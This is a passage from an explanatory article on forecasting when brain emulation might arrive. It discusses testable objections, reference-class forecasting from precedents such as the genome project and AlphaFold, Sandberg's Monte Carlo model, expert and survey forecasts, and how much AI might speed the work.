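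An emulator might not need to record every neuron in a single mouse. Researchers could record a different part of the brain in each of many mice and combine the results by cell type. The Princeton researchers did something similar with worms, but worms all have the same few hundred neurons, which researchers can identify one by one. A mouse's cortical neurons have no exact counterparts in another mouse, so the method depends on neurons of the same type being alike.

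The other option is to infer a neuron's activity from its structure. Ila Fiete, a professor at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that early studies based on connectomes "show some promise". Modellers in these studies keep the measured wiring fixed and use machine learning to fill in what they don't know, guided by knowledge of what the circuit does. If a circuit is known to detect motion, for example, they could train the model to detect motion and then check whether its neurons behave like real ones.

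Fiete acknowledges that nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do. Byrnes's argument is strongest for these circuits. If filling in the missing values requires knowing a circuit's purpose, researchers will have to reverse-engineer much of the brain before they can emulate it. They could avoid this only if a system trained on well-studied circuits also worked on circuits that nobody has explained.

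### Experiments that could settle the objections

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom quoted Szabo's standard for falsifiable designs and listed the assumptions behind emulation. These include scale separation and the claim that scientists can understand the brain's smallest relevant parts well enough to simulate them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected attempts at emulation to reveal any serious mistake, but smaller experiments could reveal it sooner and at much lower cost.

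| Objection | Experiment | Result that would support the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Copying requires reverse-engineering | Give modellers full measurements of a small circuit but hide what it does | They can't reproduce its behaviour until someone tells them what it is for |
| Wiring is not enough | Predict how an unseen fish's neurons respond when experimenters switch others on or off, with and without molecular data | Predictions from wiring alone remain poor, and molecular data improve them |
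| Brains lack scale separation | Model one well-measured circuit at several levels of detail | Each finer level predicts better, with no levelling off at any affordable cost |
| Nobody can record a whole mammal's brain | Train a system on wiring and activity from some mice, then predict activity in another mouse from its scan | Predictions are much worse than a repeat recording of the same neurons |

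The reverse-engineering experiment would work best as a blind test, like the CASP protein competition. One laboratory would discover what a circuit does and keep the result secret, while others tried to reproduce the circuit's behaviour from measurements of its parts. The experiment would also be the most direct test of the roadmap's assumption that local rules are enough.

Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded and scanned a larval zebrafish. This is a good start on the wiring experiment, but researchers would need several more fish, and would need to label molecules in them as well as map their wiring. Even then, a result in fish might not apply to mammals. The MICrONS team recorded many of the neurons in its cubic millimetre of mouse brain before slicing it, so a second such sample would be enough for a first attempt at predicting activity from structure in mice.

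Scale separation is the hardest objection to settle. A model that stops improving as modellers add detail might have reached the limit set by the brain's own noise, or it might lack some detail that nobody thought to include. Experimenters can tell these apart by repeating a stimulus many times and measuring how much the circuit's responses vary. If the model's errors are larger than that variation, the model is still missing something.

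No comparable experiment exists for the complexity brake, because Allen and Greaves didn't say how to measure understanding. A testable version would predict that characterising each new type of neuron to a fixed standard of accuracy takes more hours than characterising the one before. Neuroscientists could check that from their own records. If the hours were falling, the brake would not apply to the parts an emulator needs.

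## Which precedents are fair comparisons, and what dates do they imply?

No single precedent is a fair comparison for brain emulation as a whole. The genome project is a good guide to mapping a brain, and work on the worm is a better guide to modelling one, but recording a living mammal's whole brain has no close precedent. Forecasts for a human emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125, and most of that difference comes from assumptions that the precedents can't settle.

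### Forecasting from a class of past cases

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two ways to estimate how long a project will take. In the internal approach, a planner thinks through the project's own steps and difficulties, while in the external approach, the planner asks how long similar projects usually take.

They argued that the internal approach tends to produce dates that are too early, an error they called the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or storms. Each may be unlikely, but if ten independent hazards each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%.

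In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) described the first practical use of the external approach, in transport planning, where it was called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results and decides where the new project belongs in it.

He illustrates the method with a story about Kahneman, who joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

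If the expert had remembered only the teams that finished, he would have estimated the time correctly but missed the large chance of failure. Advocates of emulation risk the same mistake when they cite genomes, proteins and chips, which people choose as examples because they succeeded. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the similar projects people recall most easily are typically successes.

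It also gives a formula for combining the two approaches:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and actual results, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is $5.2 billion.

The method's weakness is that its answer depends on the reference class chosen. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. A broad class provides more cases, but they may have little in common with the new one. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies.

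Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a success rate from very few cases, shows how much the choice of precedents matters for brain emulation. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Reference class | Successes so far | Estimated chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, protein prediction, 6502 chip | 3 of 3 | 80% |
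| Those three, the worm and the Human Brain Project | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| The worm and the Human Brain Project | 0 of 2 | 25% |

None of these percentages is a good forecast. The five cases are not a random sample, and the worm counts as a failure only because nobody has succeeded yet. But leaving out the two brain projects raises the estimate from 57% to 80% without any new evidence about brains.

### Five precedents compared

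The precedents are more useful for identifying which features the successful ones shared. The table compares the precedents on five features that should make a project easier.

| | Human genome | Protein prediction | 6502 chip | Worm model | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known code or component rules | Yes: four letters | Partly: software learned patterns from examples | Yes: one rule for every traced transistor | No | No, for most neurons |
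| Checkable answer | Yes: sequence it again | Yes: unpublished structures | Yes: run the original programs | Partly: behaviour and incomplete recordings | No agreed test |
| Scale separation | Not needed | Yes, for the final shape | Yes, by design | Unknown | Unknown |
| Work that people can divide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Sustained funding | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | Little | Yes |
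| Result | Finished early | Accurate for most proteins | Working emulation | No great model after 40 years | No simulated human brain |

All three successes had an answer that people could check, and neither brain project fully did. Money alone doesn't separate the successes from the failures, since the Human Brain Project had far more money than the three enthusiasts who emulated the 6502.

Protein prediction is the most encouraging case for emulation, because its researchers started without a complete set of usable rules. They had enough measured structures for software to learn the patterns, and a strict test of whether it had learned them. Brain modellers might manage without a rule for every type of neuron if they had comparable data and an equally strict test.

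Five cases are too few to prove that these features caused success. Anyone scoring the cases today also knows how each one turned out, which makes it easy to pick features that match the outcomes. The comparison is more useful for identifying what earlier successes had that brain emulation lacks.

### Mapping, recording and modelling

Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the question as a partial remedy when cases seem too different to compare. Projects in different industries have very different costs, for example, but a forecaster can compare how far each went over budget. For brain emulation, a forecaster can look for separate precedents for each of the three capabilities.

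| | Mapping | Recording | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known code or component rules | Mostly, but nobody has settled which molecules to label | Mostly: a glow or voltage indicates activity | No |
| Checkable answer | Yes: another person can retrace a neuron | Partly: electrodes can check a few neurons | Partly: only where recordings exist |
| Scale separation | Not needed for tracing | Not needed | Unknown |
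| Work that people can divide | Yes | Partly, by combining different animals | Partly, circuit by circuit |
| Sustained funding | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Closest precedent | Human genome | None | Worm model, or protein prediction if data become plentiful |

Brain mapping resembles the genome project because laboratories can divide the work and check one another's results. The genome project took 13 years, so a mouse project that started in 2027 and took as long would finish in 2040. Wellcome's 2023 study also allowed up to 17 years, or until 2040 at the latest, and the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years.

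Schons's five-year path to a mouse map is much faster than this precedent. It depends on software doing nearly all the proofreading, and it needs a funder. The US National Institutes of Health aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map in place by 2033.

Recording brain activity has no close precedent from which to estimate a date, because the brain has to stay alive. Genome researchers could copy a stretch of DNA as often as they liked, and chip enthusiasts could photograph an unpowered chip for as long as they needed. A researcher recording from a mouse has one brain, which is active for a limited time and mostly too deep for light to reach.

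The two candidate precedents for modelling, protein structure prediction and the worm, imply different dates even for small animals. The CASP competition in protein structure prediction began in 1994, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded 26 years later, in 2020. If ZAPBench, the zebrafish forecasting test released in 2025, took as long, models would accurately predict a fish's brain activity in about 2051. No one has built a great model of the worm in the 40 years since its wiring was mapped. If the fly took at least as long from its 2024 map, its emulation would not arrive before 2064.

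Neither date deserves much confidence. ZAPBench started with data from one fish, while protein researchers already had many measured structures in 1994. But today's modellers have far better computers and machine learning than worm researchers had in 1986, and the 2024 fly model has predicted some reflexes. The worm's history also reflects how few people worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide work on anything close to brain emulation, even counting overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

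### A simulation of the arrival date

The most explicit forecast for a human emulation is Sandberg's 2014 model. It assumes that emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

T_hardware is the year a project can afford a large enough computer, T_scanning is the year a machine can scan a human brain in enough detail, and T_neuroscience is the year researchers can turn the scan into a running model. Nobody knows these dates, so the program draws them at random from ranges that Sandberg considered reasonable. It repeats this 100,000 times and counts how often each arrival date comes up, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

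| Input | What the model assumes |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Close to detailed models of neurons' electrical activity, give or take about one level on the 2008 roadmap's scale |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–$1 billion |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random selection of past data |
| Start of serious scanning research | Within 30 years of 2014 |
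| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to learn to interpret scans | Much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

In an invented scenario, research starts in 2028. Scanning is ready after 12 years, in 2040, interpretation is ready after 25 years, in 2053, and the computer becomes affordable in 2061. Emulation then arrives in 2061, when the last of the three requirements is met. If interpretation took 40 years instead, emulation would arrive in 2068, even if computers became affordable sooner.

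In the scenarios where emulation arrives at all, the median date is 2064. The middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% fall before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Of the alternatives that Sandberg tested, the choice of computing trend matters most.

| Computing trend | Median date, if emulation arrives | Scenarios in which hardware is never good enough |
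|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | None |

The steady exponential gives the latest date because it follows the slower long-run trend rather than the faster growth after 2000. It eventually reaches any requirement because it never levels off. The older data give an earlier median date than the main data, but this is misleading because more than half of the scenarios based on the older data never produce an emulation. The overall chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25%.

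The data don't constrain the S-shaped curves very well. For 2100, the model's 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg cites a limit of 10^40 operations per second for each kilogram of a computer that uses individual atoms as bits. To reach the top of the model's range, one dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of such a computer.

The cost of a transistor may have stopped falling, which makes the slower hardware trend more plausible than it seemed in 2014. But Fudan University has already run a network with as many simple neurons as a human brain, so if simple neurons are accurate enough for emulation, hardware may not be the last requirement to be met.

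The model also budgets for computers but not scanners, and it has no separate date for recording living brains. Sandberg says the results depend largely on his own guesses and advises taking them "with a great deal of salt". The model is mainly useful because anyone can change a guess and see how the date changes.

### Dates from people in the field

Schons forecast in 2026 that researchers could emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or larval zebrafish, in three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

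He calls these dates and budgets optimistic. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human emulation therefore extends to the late 2090s, and the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost on average 45% more than forecast.

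The human budget is hard to reconcile with Schons's estimate that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current microscope and storage prices. An entire emulation could cost tens of billions only if mapping first became several times cheaper. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so his date is for a generic human brain, not a copy of a particular person's.

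Schons based his dates on technology trends and dozens of conversations with experts, which is mostly the internal approach. Earlier forecasts by people building brain models provide one external check. Dalrymple forecast an emulation of the worm and Markram one of the human brain, and both dates passed without an emulation. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to give Schons's later dates more weight than his central ones.

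Other neuroscientists expect emulation to take much longer. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Some studied how brains store memories, and the rest had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, median if emulation arrives | Not given | Not given | 2064 |
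| Schons, optimistic | Fly or zebrafish, 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, with his added years | Not given | 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median answer | Worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |

Schons expects an emulated fly or fish at least ten years before the typical respondent expects an emulated worm, although a fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as a worm. Respondents also gave a median estimate of a 40% chance that the structure of a well-preserved dead brain contains enough information for an emulation, even in theory.

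Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded to the survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The responses also predate the 2025 advances in automated tracing and protein barcodes. Knowing how memory works doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting engineering. Still, 312 neuroscientists are a broader group than the small community that works on emulation.

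In May 2026, the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. This adds little independent support, because its article reports on the 2025 survey of the field that Schons led and one of the institute's researchers co-wrote.

### Kurzweil's deadline

In his 2010 reply to Myers, Kurzweil said that within two decades people would reverse-engineer the brain well enough to understand its basic principles. That puts his deadline at about the end of the 2020s. His prediction was about understanding the brain, not running a copy of a particular one, so it would not be proved wrong just because no human brain had been emulated by 2030.

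Researchers have about three years left and show little sign of meeting even this deadline. They still don't know what most of the brain's circuits do, and their largest detailed map of a mammal's brain covers only one cubic millimetre.

Mapping is the easiest part to measure. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 20 doublings from that sample. To map a whole human brain by the end of 2029, researchers would have to double the mapped volume about every eight weeks. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil cited for the genome, they would finish in the mid-2040s.

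His phrase "basic principles" is too vague for a strict test, so he could claim success if neuroscientists explain a few important circuits by then. Schons's forecast is easier to check because it specifies animals and budgets, but checking it would still require agreement on what counts as an accurate emulation.

### Would AI bring the dates forward?

AI has already sped up mapping, because people have traced enough neurons for software to learn from. Schons expects more speedups of this kind but doubts that they will extend to the whole project. He points to slow laboratory work, expensive equipment, practical skills that take years to learn, and ethical questions about research on human brain tissue. New findings could also lengthen the project, for example if modellers discover that they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule instead of a few.

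A simple formula shows how laboratory work limits the gain:

total time = L + D/s

Here L is the years of laboratory work, D is the years of digital work at today's speed, and s is how many times faster AI makes the digital work. Suppose a human emulation would take 22 years without this speedup, until 2048, divided equally between laboratory and digital work. If AI made the digital work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 12 years. Even if the digital work took no time, the total would still be 11 years. The equal split is invented, but whenever some of the work has to happen in a laboratory, that work limits how much AI can shorten the total this way.

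People who expect AI to take over most scientific research can reply that L isn't fixed. AI systems might design faster microscopes, operate laboratory robots and choose experiments that reveal more. More money can also shorten some steps. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain requires about 100 microscope-years of imaging. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so the same method would take about 240,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 24,000 microscopes, and finishing in one would require 240,000.

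Other steps are much harder to speed up. An experiment on how synapses change over a month takes a month. Neurons grown in a dish need weeks or months to mature. A careful team would also want a working mouse emulation before it cut up a human brain, because it couldn't go back for a measurement it had missed. Very capable AI could plausibly reduce decades of work to years, but probably not to weeks. In that case, the date of the first human emulation would depend mainly on when such AI arrived, and precedents such as the genome project are of very little help in predicting that.

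Faster AI could also weaken one reason to fund brain emulation. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it would help give AI human values, but AI is developing so quickly that he is now less certain it would. He still sees other uses for emulations, such as running some mental health experiments on a computer before trying them on living brains, but funders may not consider those worth tens of billions of dollars.
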